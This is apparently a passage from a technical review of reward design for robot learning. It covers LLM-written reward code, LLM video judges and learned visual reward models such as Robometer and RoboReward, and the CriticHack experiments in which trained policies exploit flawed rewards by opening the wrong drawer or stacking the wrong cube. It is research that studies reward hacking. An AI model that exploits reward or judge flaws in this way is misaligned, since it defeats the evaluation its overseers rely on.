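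The sparse reward worked perfectly for pushing and pulling a cube, but almost never produced a success on the other ten tabletop tasks. The human-written dense rewards did much better, but failed on PlugCharger and reached only 15% success on inserting a peg. The searches had an advantage over these fixed rewards because they could test 20 reward functions on each tabletop task and 40 on each humanoid task. A full search by the Reward Design Agent took 20 to 40 GPU hours per tabletop task and 240 to 360 per humanoid task.

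### The thrown package

Success and instruction-following diverged most clearly on a humanoid task. The robot had to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. Lee and colleagues report that policies trained on the human-written and Eureka rewards kicked or threw the package instead. In their detailed results, policies trained on the human-written reward never delivered the package. Eureka's policies delivered it in 95% of rollouts, but their instruction-following rating was only 0.29.

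The earlier case of a robot that pushed a can instead of grasping it was hard to judge because nobody had specified the method. Here the instruction explicitly required contact and a push, but Lee and colleagues wrote it themselves because HumanoidBench has no written instructions. Throwing the package satisfies the benchmark's success test but violates their instruction. Eureka received the same instruction, but its feedback did not show whether the robot had followed it.

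The Reward Design Agent's early policies for this task also succeeded in the wrong way, because the humanoid leaned on the box with its torso. Their success rate was 100%, but their rating was 0.30. Later rounds raised the rating to about 0.68 without lowering the success rate. If Lee and colleagues had tracked success alone, they would have had no reason to continue.

In one reported revision, GPT-5 noted that the humanoid was pushing with its torso and forearms, so it changed the subtask to require both palms on the back of the box. The revised code multiplied the reward for moving the box forward by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. A humanoid with one hand far from the box would therefore receive little reward for pushing it.

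But the new code still has a weakness, because its contact score depends on where the hands are, not on whether they touch the box. For a hand at distance d metres from the centre of the box's rear face, the score is exp(−5d), multiplied by a factor close to 1 when the hand is behind the box. Two hands hovering 10 cm behind the centre each score about 0.60, while two palms pressed against the box 20 cm to either side of it each score only about 0.36. A humanoid could therefore earn more by pushing with its torso while its hands hover near the centre than by pushing at the same speed with its hands placed widely apart. Lee and colleagues do not report that a policy did this. Using contact forces from the simulator would avoid the problem.

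GPT-5's analysis of a rollout from before this revision also describes behavior similar to that of the hovering robot discussed earlier. The humanoid brought the box very near the target and then stayed pressed against it from about step 312 to step 499, without ever passing the success test. During those steps, it received about 0.92 out of 1 on the distance-to-target part of the reward.

### How independent was the judge?

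Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-5 to rate the final videos, to reduce bias. GPT-5 was given up to 20 images per query along with the reward values, while GPT-4.1 was given up to 50 images and no reward values. But OpenAI developed both models, and both judged the robot from rendered images. If both tend to overrate the same scenes, the Reward Design Agent will favour rewards that produce those scenes, and GPT-4.1 will then rate the results too highly. Eureka would benefit less from such shared errors because its search does not select for GPT-5's approval of the videos.

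The results for individual humanoid tasks give some reason for concern:

| Task | Eureka success | Eureka rating | Reward Design Agent success | Reward Design Agent rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push an object | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Deliver a package | 0.95 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Go through a door | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Basketball | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

In the basketball task, the Reward Design Agent never succeeded but received a perfect rating from GPT-4.1. Lee and colleagues say the rewards for catching the ball discouraged the robot from learning to throw it into the basket, which suggests that GPT-4.1 made an error, although the success test could have been too strict. GPT-4.1's instructions reserved the top two ratings for rollouts that achieved the goal, so a robot that never made a basket should have received at most 3 out of 5.

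The basketball task accounts for much of the Reward Design Agent's lead. Lee and colleagues say they divided the ratings by 5, which would make 0.20 the lowest possible result. Several results are 0.00, so they presumably rescaled the ratings so that 1 became 0 and 5 became 1. A rating of 3 would then become 0.50. Lowering the basketball result from 1.00 to 0.50 would reduce the agent's average on HumanoidBench from 0.70 to about 0.58, and its lead over Eureka from 0.23 to 0.11.

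The PlugCharger results suggest a similar error. The agent's policies succeeded in 67% of rollouts but again received a perfect rating. If each of the 15 filmed rollouts had an independent two-thirds chance of success, all of them would succeed only about 0.2% of the time. If two training runs had always succeeded and the third had always failed, five of the videos would have shown failures. The success test requires the charger to be within 5 mm of its final position, and a judge could easily miss a gap that small in a video.

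The small number of training runs adds further uncertainty. Eureka leads in success on HumanoidBench by 0.52 to 0.42, but each average covers only 12 runs, three seeds on each of four tasks. Changing one run from complete failure to complete success would raise a method's average by 0.08.

There is also evidence that the visual feedback did more than please a related judge. Lee and colleagues added the parts of their system to Eureka one at a time and averaged the results for PlugCharger and the package task:

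| System | Success | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Starting each round from the best earlier policy | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Adding visual analysis of rollouts | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Adding subtasks (full Reward Design Agent) | 1.00 | 0.84 |

Visual analysis raised the success rate by 28 points on the benchmarks' own tests, which do not use a language model. The benefit of the subtasks is less certain, because the main results for the same two tasks give the full system an average of about 0.83, not 1.00, and 0.83 is no better than visual analysis alone.

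A stronger test of the package result would use the simulator's contact data. For every rollout, an engineer could measure how much of the package's journey it spent in contact with both hands, and record whether it ever left the ground. People who did not know which system had produced each video could also judge whether the robot had followed the instruction. Neither check would depend on a model related to GPT-5, and the contact data would reveal whether the humanoid had pushed the package with its torso while its hands hovered nearby.

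## Tests of learned reward models on recorded rollouts

A learned reward model needs only camera images and an instruction, so engineers can use it outside a simulator, where reward code doesn't have exact object positions. Researchers check how reliable its scores are by comparing them with human labels or simulator records on a fixed set of recorded rollouts.

### From video to score

Most of these models start from a vision-language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of images and text. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adapts Qwen3-VL-4B, which has four billion parameters. The adapted model takes the instruction and eight frames of video as input. For each frame, it outputs a progress score and a probability that the task is complete, using only that frame and the earlier ones. The progress score is an average of ten values between 0 and 1, weighted by the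 probability the model assigns to each. If the model splits its probability equally between "barely started" and "nearly finished", the score is about 0.5, the same as for a half-finished task.

Frame t of a successful demonstration with T frames gets a progress target of t/T, so the model learns to treat half the video as half the task. Most targets come from this rule, although people supplied some scores for partly completed tasks. The rule makes no sense for a failed attempt, in which progress may rise and fall, so Liang and colleagues also trained the model to predict which of two videos shows the task done better. Some pairs contain a demonstration and a failed attempt at the same task. Others pair a demonstration with a video of a different task, which gets a progress target of zero, or with a copy of itself in which a section plays backwards. These comparisons don't require scores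 for failed attempts, so the training set of about 1.06 million trajectories could include many of them.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026; not the Reward Design Agent team) presents a model that gives a whole rollout one score, from 1 for no success to 5 for perfect completion. The team chose a graded score because, in simulated tests, policies learned faster when a learned reward model scored progress than when it judged only success or failure.

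Public robot datasets consist mostly of successes, so Lee and colleagues created examples of failure by cutting some successful videos short and pairing others with a new instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure when the instruction is to clean the pot. They used GPT-5 mini to analyse the videos, plan the new instructions and check the resulting scores. They also added trials from RoboArena, in which people had scored policies on real robots, and trained models with four and eight billion parameters on 45,072 examples.

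The instructions for GPT-5 mini's check are inconsistent about wrong objects. They list handling the wrong object as an example of a score of 1, but later list wrong object identity as an example of a 3. They also require GPT-5 mini to reject any example whose instruction names a different main object from the one in the video. If GPT-5 mini followed that rule literally, it rejected many of the examples that could have taught the reward model to penalise wrong-object failures.

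### Comparing scores with labels

The RoboReward benchmark has 2,831 examples, with task descriptions that do not occur in the training set. One person checked each label against the video, and the team discarded those that did not match. The main measure is the *mean absolute error*, the average distance between the predicted score and the label. Of the 22 models, the larger RoboReward model has the lowest error, 0.665, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.691. The smaller RoboReward model has an error of 0.845, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained for robotics, has 0.906.

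An average error of 0.665 could come from a model that is one level off on two rollouts in three. It could also come from a model that scores five rollouts in six exactly right and gives the sixth a perfect score when the robot achieved nothing. The second model would be far more dangerous to train on. The average also weights all data sources equally, so RoboArena, with 1,000 examples, counts no more than a source with 19. On videos of a two-armed robot handling a towel, the larger RoboReward model's error is 1.394, more than twice its average.

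The labels depend partly on one of the models under test, because GPT-5 mini helped to produce them and the human reviewers saw its explanation before they accepted or rejected a label. On the whole benchmark, GPT-5 mini has an error of 0.691, much lower than the 0.892 of Qwen3-VL 8B, the model from which the larger RoboReward was trained. On RoboArena, where people gave the scores, GPT-5 mini's error is slightly higher, at 0.862 against 0.847. We would expect this if some labels share GPT-5 mini's mistakes, but RoboArena also differs from the other sources in other ways.

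The RoboArena results also raise doubt about whether training on artificial failures helps a model judge natural ones. When the smaller RoboReward model is trained without artificial failures, its overall error rises from 0.845 to 1.450, but its error on RoboArena barely changes, from 0.806 to 0.797. Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena's failures, which all come from one robot platform, are too narrow to train a general model. But much of the rest of the benchmark consists of failures made by the same relabelling and cutting, so the model may partly have learned to recognise artificial failures. Testing this would require natural failures from other robots.

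Liang and colleagues collected their own test videos at several universities, in scenes that none of the models had trained on. (They give the number of trajectories as 976 in one place and 571 in another.) They trained versions of Robometer with and without its main ingredients and compared them on three measures:

| Training | Progress against time | Ranking of rollouts | Success minus failure |
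|---|---|---|---|
| Progress targets only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed rollouts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The first measure is the correlation between predicted progress and time in successful videos. A model that output only the elapsed time would score a perfect 1. The second uses pairs of failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task, and is the share of pairs the model ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly. The third is the average gap between the final scores of successes and failures. The ranking score doubles from row to row while the correlation with time barely changes, so the first column alone shows almost none of the improvement.

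The two RoboReward models score 0.50 and 0.47 on the ranking measure, compared with 0.64 for Robometer. Part of this gap may come from ties, which count as neither right nor wrong and are more common when a model can give only five scores.

### DenseReward's error of 0.081

*DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) generates robot failures in simulation, because cutting or relabelling a successful video cannot show what a dropped object looks like. A program divides each task into reaching, grasping, lifting, moving and placing, then disturbs one of these stages. It may shift the grasp target so that the gripper misses the object, or twist the arm while moving the object until it drops. The progress label rises until the error and then declines. This method produced 12,000 episodes in the simulator Isaac Sim. Episodes from DROID, a collection of real-robot data, and from the simulated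 benchmarks RoboSuite and LIBERO brought the total to 27,000.

They set some of these data aside for testing and measured each model's mean absolute error at single time steps, on a scale from 0 to 1. Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL in the table are general-purpose vision-language models.

| Model | Overall | DROID | Isaac Sim | RoboSuite | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseReward | 0.081 | 0.259 | 0.081 | 0.051 | 0.044 |
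| RoboReward-8B | 0.230 | 0.484 | 0.185 | 0.172 | 0.431 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.275 | 0.534 | 0.269 | 0.179 | 0.470 |
| Molmo2-4B | 0.282 | 0.506 | 0.282 | 0.187 | 0.478 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.289 | 0.532 | 0.285 | 0.195 | 0.478 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.293 | 0.538 | 0.305 | 0.180 | 0.502 |
| Molmo2-8B | 0.335 | 0.480 | 0.307 | 0.303 | 0.455 |
| Robometer | 0.366 | 0.521 | 0.328 | 0.345 | 0.468 |

DenseReward's error of 0.081 is for a test set that is mostly simulated. In each row, the overall average and the results for the four sources imply that only about 9% of the test set came from DROID. DenseReward's error on DROID is more than three times as large, though still the lowest.

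The comparison also favours DenseReward because the labels follow Fang and colleagues' definition of progress, which DenseReward was trained on. Robometer was trained to track elapsed time, and RoboReward to grade finished episodes. If the labels were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model that always output 0.5 would have an error of 0.25, lower than most of the baselines. A model that always output half the correct score would have the same error, yet it would rank every pair of rollouts correctly. Robometer's error of 0.366 may therefore partly reflect a different scale. It comes last here but beats RoboReward in Liang and colleagues' ranking test. Each of the three models comes first on the test set built by its developers.

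### RoboReward's false positives on a real robot

Liang and colleagues also tried Robometer and RoboReward-4B as rewards on a real robot arm. Starting from a pretrained policy that succeeded 20% of the time, they trained one policy with each model. Each model supplied the reward and ended the episode when its output indicated success. The success rate rose to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. On a second task with two stages, it rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and did not rise with RoboReward.

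Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to false positives. RoboReward often gave its maximum score when the robot had done something else, such as picking up the wrong object. The episode then ended early as a success, and the policy learned to repeat the mistake.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment was small. Each success rate comes from 20 trials, so the 95% interval for the 30-point difference runs from about 2 to 53 points. RoboReward was also trained to score finished episodes, while this experiment used it on unfinished ones as well. A model that can end the episode at any time has many chances to produce a false positive, as with the any-moment success rule described earlier.

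### An average over kinds of failure

Luo and colleagues found that Robometer has a similar weakness that doesn't show in its overall accuracy. They ran the initial policy 512 times on the task of opening the middle drawer. It succeeded in 17.2% of rollouts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The other 68.7% failed in other ways, and most of those made little progress.

Luo and colleagues measured accuracy by the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the pairwise ranking test described earlier. It is the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure, so 0.5 is chance. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, but it was only 0.539 when they compared successes only with wrong-drawer failures. With so few rollouts of each kind, the 95% interval for the lower figure is roughly 0.45 to 0.63, so Robometer may have done no better than chance on this comparison.

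Both figures can be true because the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

A = λ · A(wrong drawer) + (1 − λ) · A(other failures)

Here λ is the share of failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer. That share is 14.1/(14.1 + 68.7), or about 0.17. For the total to come to 0.850, the AUROC against other failures must be about 0.914:

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

Robometer is good at telling an open drawer from a fumbled attempt, and 83% of the comparisons test only that. Its handling of wrong-drawer failures could therefore move the overall figure only between 0.76, if every such failure outscored every success, and 0.93, if every success scored higher.

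The overall AUROC also depends on the policy. Suppose a more skilled policy opens the middle drawer in 45% of rollouts, opens the wrong one in 45%, and fumbles in only 10%. If Robometer scores each kind of rollout as before, its AUROC falls from 0.85 to 0.61, because most failures are now wrong-drawer rollouts, which are harder to distinguish from successes than fumbles are.

In a second study, Luo and colleagues pooled rollouts from before and after training, starting from a different initial policy. The overall AUROC was 0.813, but the AUROC between successes and wrong-drawer failures was only 0.372, meaning that Robometer usually scored these failures higher than successes. When the instruction was changed to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to rollouts that opened the middle one. Its scores apparently reflected the instruction to open a drawer but not which drawer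 the instruction named.

Robometer's training included videos paired with the wrong instruction, and it did well when Liang and colleagues tested it on such pairs. But they chose the tasks at random, and two random tasks usually differ more obviously than two drawers of the same cabinet. Their failure-detection test would not have exposed the problem either, because all 70 failures were irreversible mishaps, such as drops and spills, or attempts that stalled or stopped too early.

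Reporting the AUROC separately for each kind of failure would reveal the weakness. Unlike a ranking measure, the average scores also indicate how training should change the frequency of each outcome. In the first study, successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all rollouts. By the rule for weak optimization explained earlier, training should make both successes and wrong-drawer failures more common.

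### What a fixed set can show

Error rates measured on recorded rollouts apply only to similar rollouts, and optimization may favour behaviour that the recorded policies rarely produced. Suppose a reward model gives a perfect score to one strange pose that occurs in one ordinary rollout in 5,000. A test set of 2,831 rollouts, the size of RoboReward's, has a 57% chance of containing no example of it. A training run in Luo and colleagues' experiments takes 5,040 rollouts, so the policy has a 64% chance of reaching the pose at least once, even if its behaviour never changes.

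Enlarging the test set is a slow way to find such errors. Luo and colleagues recommend testing a reward model on rollouts from the policy it will train, and checking how it scores coherent failures such as opening the wrong drawer. This catches errors the policy already triggers, but not those it would trigger only after training changes it. Wan and colleagues list two other ways to validate a verifier: training a policy on it and searching for inputs it scores wrongly.

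Fixed-set tests are still worth running first, mainly because they need far fewer rollouts than training a policy. Luo and colleagues used 120 to 512 rollouts for each test of an initial policy, at most about a tenth of a training run. The recordings can also be reused, so Lee and colleagues could test 22 models on the same videos, and anyone can repeat the comparison with a new model.

These tests can also rule out poor reward models before they are used on a robot. The two worst models on the RoboReward benchmark have errors of 1.485 and 1.607, which are higher than the 1.2 a model would get by always answering 3 if the five scores were equally common. A few videos can be enough to expose a serious fault. On a task that involved pulling out a drawer, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to a rollout in which the drawer stayed shut and only 2 to one in which the robot opened it.

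There is some evidence that reward models that do better on recorded rollouts also train better policies. On three simulated tasks, Lee and colleagues trained policies with reward models of varying quality and found a correlation of 0.83 between a model's accuracy on held-out rollouts and the policy's success. On a real robot, they compared RoboReward-8B with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which has a higher benchmark error. At moving a toy monkey, policies succeeded in 50% of trials when trained with rewards from RoboReward-8B, 10% with rewards from Gemini and 75% with rewards from a person. At opening a drawer, the figures were 80%, 45% and 90%.

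This evidence is better for discarding bad models than for choosing between good ones. The simulated comparison included a model with no training on the task and others at early stages of training, and a high correlation is easier to obtain across such a wide range of quality. The correlation does not show that a model with an error of 0.665 will train a better policy than one with an error of 0.691. A model with a low average error can also still have a harmful bias. RoboReward-8B was the most accurate model on its own benchmark, but it made wrong-drawer failures more common when Luo and colleagues used it to train policies.

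## Training robot policies against learned visual rewards

The drawer results mentioned earlier come from *CriticHack*, an October 2026 preprint. Luo and colleagues trained some policies on learned rewards and others on the simulator's measure of task completion, then counted the behaviors in each group.

### Opening the wrong drawer

The robot uses a *diffusion policy*, a neural network that starts from random noise and refines it in several steps into a short series of arm movements. A drawer rollout lasts 300 simulator steps, and the policy chooses new movements every four. Luo and colleagues trained the policy with PPO for 40 rounds of 126 rollouts. After each rollout, they gave Robometer eight video frames and the instruction to open the middle drawer. The policy's only reward for each rollout was Robometer's estimated probability of success at the last frame.

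The control policies trained on a completion reward, which is the middle drawer's final opening divided by 54 mm and capped at 1. A rollout succeeds if that opening reaches 54 mm. It counts as a wrong-object failure if the middle drawer falls short of this and the robot pulls the upper drawer, which starts partly open, more than 20 mm further out. All policies ran from the same 512 random seeds before and after training.

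Training started from one of two policies. The first had learned only from demonstrations. It succeeded in 17.2% of rollouts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The second, called the warm start, used a different drawer layout and had already trained on scores from both RoboReward-8B and Robometer. It succeeded in 23.0% of rollouts and opened the wrong drawer in 16.6%. The table shows how training changed these rates, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

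| Start | Reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Robometer | 5 | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
| Demonstrations | RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 |
| Demonstrations | Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 ± 3.2 | +11.1 ± 3.4 |
| Demonstrations | Completion, at the end | 5 | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |
| Warm start | Robometer | 5 | +8.4 ± 3.6 | +3.8 ± 3.0 |
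| Warm start | Completion, throughout | 3 | +13.3 ± 3.7 | −1.6 ± 2.9 |
| Warm start | Completion, at the end | 1 | +19.1 ± 4.1 | −1.0 ± 3.5 |

From the demonstration start, Robometer produced 9.2 points more wrong-object failures than the completion reward, with an interval of 5.4 to 13.0. These failures increased by 9.2 to 13.5 points in every Robometer run and by at most 4.1 points in every completion run. Of the 252 ways to split the ten runs into two groups of five, only the actual split and its mirror image give a gap this large, so the probability of such a result would be 2/252, or 0.008, if the choice of reward made no difference. Three more runs with each reward on a second machine gave a similar result.

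The success rate also overstates Robometer's benefit, because rollouts that open both drawers count as successes. Over all eight Robometer runs, the share of rollouts that opened the middle drawer and left the upper one alone rose by 4.8 points, compared with 10.8 for the completion reward. The share that succeeded but also pulled the upper drawer out by more than 20 mm rose by 5.1 points, about half of Robometer's extra successes. That share rose by 3.7 points under the completion reward, which doesn't penalize disturbing another drawer.

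Luo and colleagues ruled out two other explanations for the gap. The Robometer policies had moved about as far from the initial policy as the completion policies had, so more aggressive training does not explain it. The gap also stayed between 7.9 and 10.9 points for every limit they tried from 5 to 50 mm, so it does not come from the choice of 20 mm.

Robometer's published recipe might have avoided the problem, because it uses predicted progress as well as the success probability. But in 4,464 rollouts by simpler policies that had also trained on Robometer, the success test that ends the recipe's step penalties fired on 89% of wrong-object failures and 73% of successes. Opening the wrong drawer therefore ended the penalties more reliably than opening the right one. It also ended them sooner, at step 236 on average compared with step 295 in successes.

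### Reward at every step

The failure could have come from rewarding the robot throughout a rollout or from rewarding it for the wrong behaviour, and the warm-start runs help separate these two causes. One version of the completion reward gave credit after each of the policy's 75 decisions for any further opening of the middle drawer, and another gave all the credit at the end. Wrong-object failures did not clearly rise under either version, but they did rise under Robometer, which gave its reward only at the end.

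In this task, a dense reward was neither necessary nor sufficient for the failure. The two kinds of reward credited different behaviour. On the warm start's initial rollouts, Robometer scored wrong-object failures higher on average (0.70) than successes (0.63), whereas the completion reward gives no credit for moving the upper drawer.

This does not show that dense rewards are safe in general, because this reward gives the robot nothing for lingering, unlike the one in the hovering example.

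The experiments also did not test giving the robot a learned score at each step. Even for Robometer's recipe, Luo and colleagues added up the step rewards and gave the policy the total at the end. There is some reason to expect step-by-step scores to be worse. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that built Robometer, compared 27 systems for judging robots on 1,117 real videos. The best final scores ranked whole rollouts well enough for choosing between them, but scores for individual moments tracked how much of the rollout had elapsed more closely than the actual state of the task.

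### Where the new failures came from

Each trained policy ran from the same seeds as the initial policy, so their rollouts can be paired. The five warm-start Robometer runs give 2,560 pairs. In 302 of them, a failure that did not involve the wrong object became a success, and in 189 such a failure became a wrong-object failure. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Training mostly replaced fumbled attempts with coherent ones that opened either the right drawer or the wrong one.

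The reweighting rule described earlier predicts this pattern, because both actions score well above the average rollout. Luo and colleagues also used the rule to estimate the size of the changes, by reweighting the initial rollouts until the average score had risen as much as it did in training. For the demonstration start, this gave increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures. The measured increases, over all eight runs, were 10.0 and 10.2. The estimate was close for success but too low for wrong-object failures, perhaps because training also creates behaviour absent from the initial rollouts.

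Much simpler policies allowed a closer test of the rule. Their main network stayed fixed, and training adjusted only how often the policy started from each of 24 noise sequences. For the drawer version of this setup, the rule gives the best possible policy almost exactly. Across 26 combinations of task, reward model and training run, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures was 0.89. The predictions used the reward gain from training, so they could not have been made entirely in advance.

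One drawer run also applied stronger optimization to a simpler policy, using GRPO, another learning algorithm. Wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 rollouts, and successes fell from 12 to 4. The falling success rate would have alerted an engineer here, unlike in the main drawer experiment.

Only 11 of the 20 runs with simpler policies clearly increased wrong-object failures on at least one version of their task. Training with LIV, a reward model that compares the last image with the instruction, increased these failures in all four stacking runs when the wrong cube was blue, but in none of the six drawer runs.

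### Predictions on a stacking task

In the stacking task, the robot must put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a second cube, the decoy, lies nearby. The initial policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy, and it mostly chose a cube by its position. When Luo and colleagues swapped the two cubes, the policy largely kept reaching for the same place and so stacked the other cube. A wrong stack therefore replaces a correct one, so it has to be compared with a correct stack instead of with the average rollout.

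When the decoy was a slightly different red from the target, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position, whether that cube was the target or the decoy. With the decoy there, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55, compared with 0.52 and 0.73 with the target there. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong stacks would become more common only when the decoy was in the second position. Training on Robometer's rewards raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and lowered it from 18% to zero in the other. With the decoy in the second position, policies trained on the simulator's success signal made no wrong stacks after training, so the rates under the two rewards differed by 68.8 percentage points (interval 61.0 to 76.9).

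A third experiment kept the target in the first position but used a blue decoy in half of the rollouts. Robometer gave blue stacks low scores, averaging 0.17 when the decoy was in the second position. The policy tended to prefer the same position for both colours, so Luo and colleagues predicted that training on the blue rollouts would make it choose the target more often even when the decoy was red. If the policy had learned separately for each colour, correct stacks should have become a smaller share of all stacks in the red-decoy scenes. Instead, correct stacks became a larger share with both colours, and wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero.

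These results are good evidence for the explanation, because the same reward model helped or harmed the policy depending on which cube was in which position. Even with the same cubes in the same positions, a policy could learn either to stack the wrong cube or never to stack it, depending on whether other training scenes contained a blue cube.

### Trials on a real robot

Luo and colleagues then ran drawer policies from the demonstration start on a Franka Research 3 robot arm, using a cabinet built to the dimensions of the simulated one. All the reinforcement learning took place in simulation, and the policies did not train further on the robot. The re-rendered reward in the last row is a modified version of Robometer that is explained later in this section. Each row gives the results of 120 trials, which for the trained policies consist of 40 trials from each of three runs.

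| Policy | Wrong-object failures | Success | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 8.3% | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| Robometer | 24.2% | 17.5% | 58.3% |
| Completion | 10.0% | 20.0% | 70.0% |
| Re-rendered Robometer | 10.8% | 18.3% | 70.8% |

The rate of wrong-object failures was 14.2 percentage points higher for the Robometer policies than for the completion policies, with an interval of 4.2 to 25.0. The team had chosen this comparison as the main result before the first trial. Each Robometer run opened the wrong drawer in 9 to 11 of its 40 trials, and each completion run did so in 3 to 5. The team randomized the order of the trials in the first three rows within each round, so a gradual change in the robot or cabinet is unlikely to explain the gap.

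The rise in success is less certain. The Robometer policies succeeded 6.7 points more often than the initial policy, but the interval runs from −2.5 to 15.9. An earlier trial from the warm start found a difference in wrong-object failures in the same direction, but with one run per reward and 40 attempts per policy, it was too small to be conclusive.

The trials test whether behavior learned in simulation carries over to a real robot. Training on the robot itself might give a different result, because the scores can differ on real video. On real videos of the initial policy, however, Robometer scored wrong-object failures higher than successes, with averages of 0.59 and 0.34. The average across all trials was 0.10.

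### A check before training

Luo and colleagues turned the reweighting rule into a check that engineers can run on a reward model before using it:

1. Run the initial policy once on the evaluation scenes.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of wrong-object failures with that of the rollouts they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make these failures more common.

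A program can supply the labels in simulation, and a person can supply them for a real robot by watching the videos. Luo and colleagues applied the check to nine combinations of task, starting policy and reward. In the table, "comparison score" is the average over all rollouts in the drawer task and over correct stacks in the stacking task. The last column is the rate of wrong-object failures with the learned reward minus the rate with a reward from the simulator, in percentage points.

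| Experiment | Wrong-object score | Comparison score | Prediction | Wrong-object rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Rise (made afterwards) | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Rise | 14% → 26% | +9.7 |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Rise | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
| Drawer, warm start, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Rise (made afterwards) | 17% → 20% | +5.3 |
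| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No rise | 14% → 16% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, target first, red decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | Rise | 20% → 69% | +68.8 |
| Stacking, target second, red decoy | 0.52 | 0.73 | No rise | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, target first, both decoys | 0.45 | 0.67 | No rise | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No rise | 20% → 0% | 0.0 |

All nine predictions were correct, and seven of them were made before training. Guessing would get all seven right less than 1% of the time. But these seven experiments started from only two policies, and all but one used Robometer in some form, so they are weaker evidence than seven independent experiments would be.

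The check predicts the direction of a change but is a poor guide to its size. In the drawer task, the margin between the two scores was only 0.07 for Robometer's recipe and 0.36 for the warm start, yet the recipe produced the larger gap in wrong-object failures. Scoring scales also differ between reward models, so the same margin can mean different things.

The fourth step requires some judgment about which numbers to compare. In the stacking task with the target second, wrong stacks averaged 0.52 and all rollouts averaged 0.34. An engineer who compared these two numbers, as in the drawer task, would have predicted that wrong stacks would become more common, but they disappeared. Choosing the right comparison required knowing that the policy picked cubes by position, which Luo and colleagues learned by swapping the cubes.

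A reward that passes the check can still cause problems in training. As shown earlier, strong optimization can favour a few very high scores that barely affect an average. The check also covers only the kinds of failure that someone has labelled.

Stopping training early is a weak remedy for a reward that fails the check. Under Robometer, wrong-object failures rose from their warm-start level by 0.7 points after 10 rounds, 2.0 after 20, 2.7 after 30 and 3.8 after 40. Success also rose over those rounds, so stopping sooner would have avoided some of these failures but given up some of the gain in success.

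### Putting the other objects back

To fix the reward itself, Luo and colleagues removed the credit the robot earned by moving objects the instruction does not name. After each rollout, a program restores the simulator to each of the eight moments that Robometer receives as images. It returns every unnamed object to its starting position, leaves the robot and the named objects where they were, and renders the images again. If the robot opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one, the new images show the upper drawer in its original position and the middle drawer still shut. This *re-rendered reward* uses the same reward model and needs no success labels.

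The repair worked on both tasks. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had raised wrong stacks to 69%, all three runs with the re-rendered reward ended with no wrong stacks, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the drawer task, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by 1.9 ± 3.7, almost the same as with the completion reward. On the real robot, the re-rendered policies opened the wrong drawer 13.3 points less often than the Robometer policies, with an interval of 3.3 to 23.3. Those trials took place after the others, so a change in the setup could have contributed to the difference.

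Rendering the images a second time might have changed Robometer's scores on its own, so Luo and colleagues rendered them again without moving anything back. Failures still rose, which showed that putting the objects back was what mattered. The three stacking runs ended with between 47 and 91 wrong stacks out of 128, compared with 26 at the start. In the one drawer run, wrong-object failures rose from 72 to 133 out of 512.

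Two simpler repairs failed. The first gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm. But 85 of the initial policy's 88 successful drawer rollouts had moved another drawer that far, and training under this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. The second subtracted the score Robometer gave when the instruction named the upper drawer. Robometer's scores for the two instructions hardly differed, and the difference ranked wrong-object failures above successes.

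The re-rendered reward hides whatever the robot did to objects the instruction doesn't name, so a robot that knocked a glass off a shelf would lose no reward for it. In the drawer runs, the share of all rollouts that pulled the upper drawer out by more than 20 mm still rose by 4.7 points, about as much as under the completion reward. The method would also fail when the robot has to move something the instruction leaves out. If the instruction is to fetch a spoon from a covered pot, the program would show the lid back on the pot and hide the robot's progress.

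It also requires a simulator that can return to earlier moments and a list of the objects named in each instruction. A robot trained in the real world would need a way to edit its video instead.

### How widely the results apply

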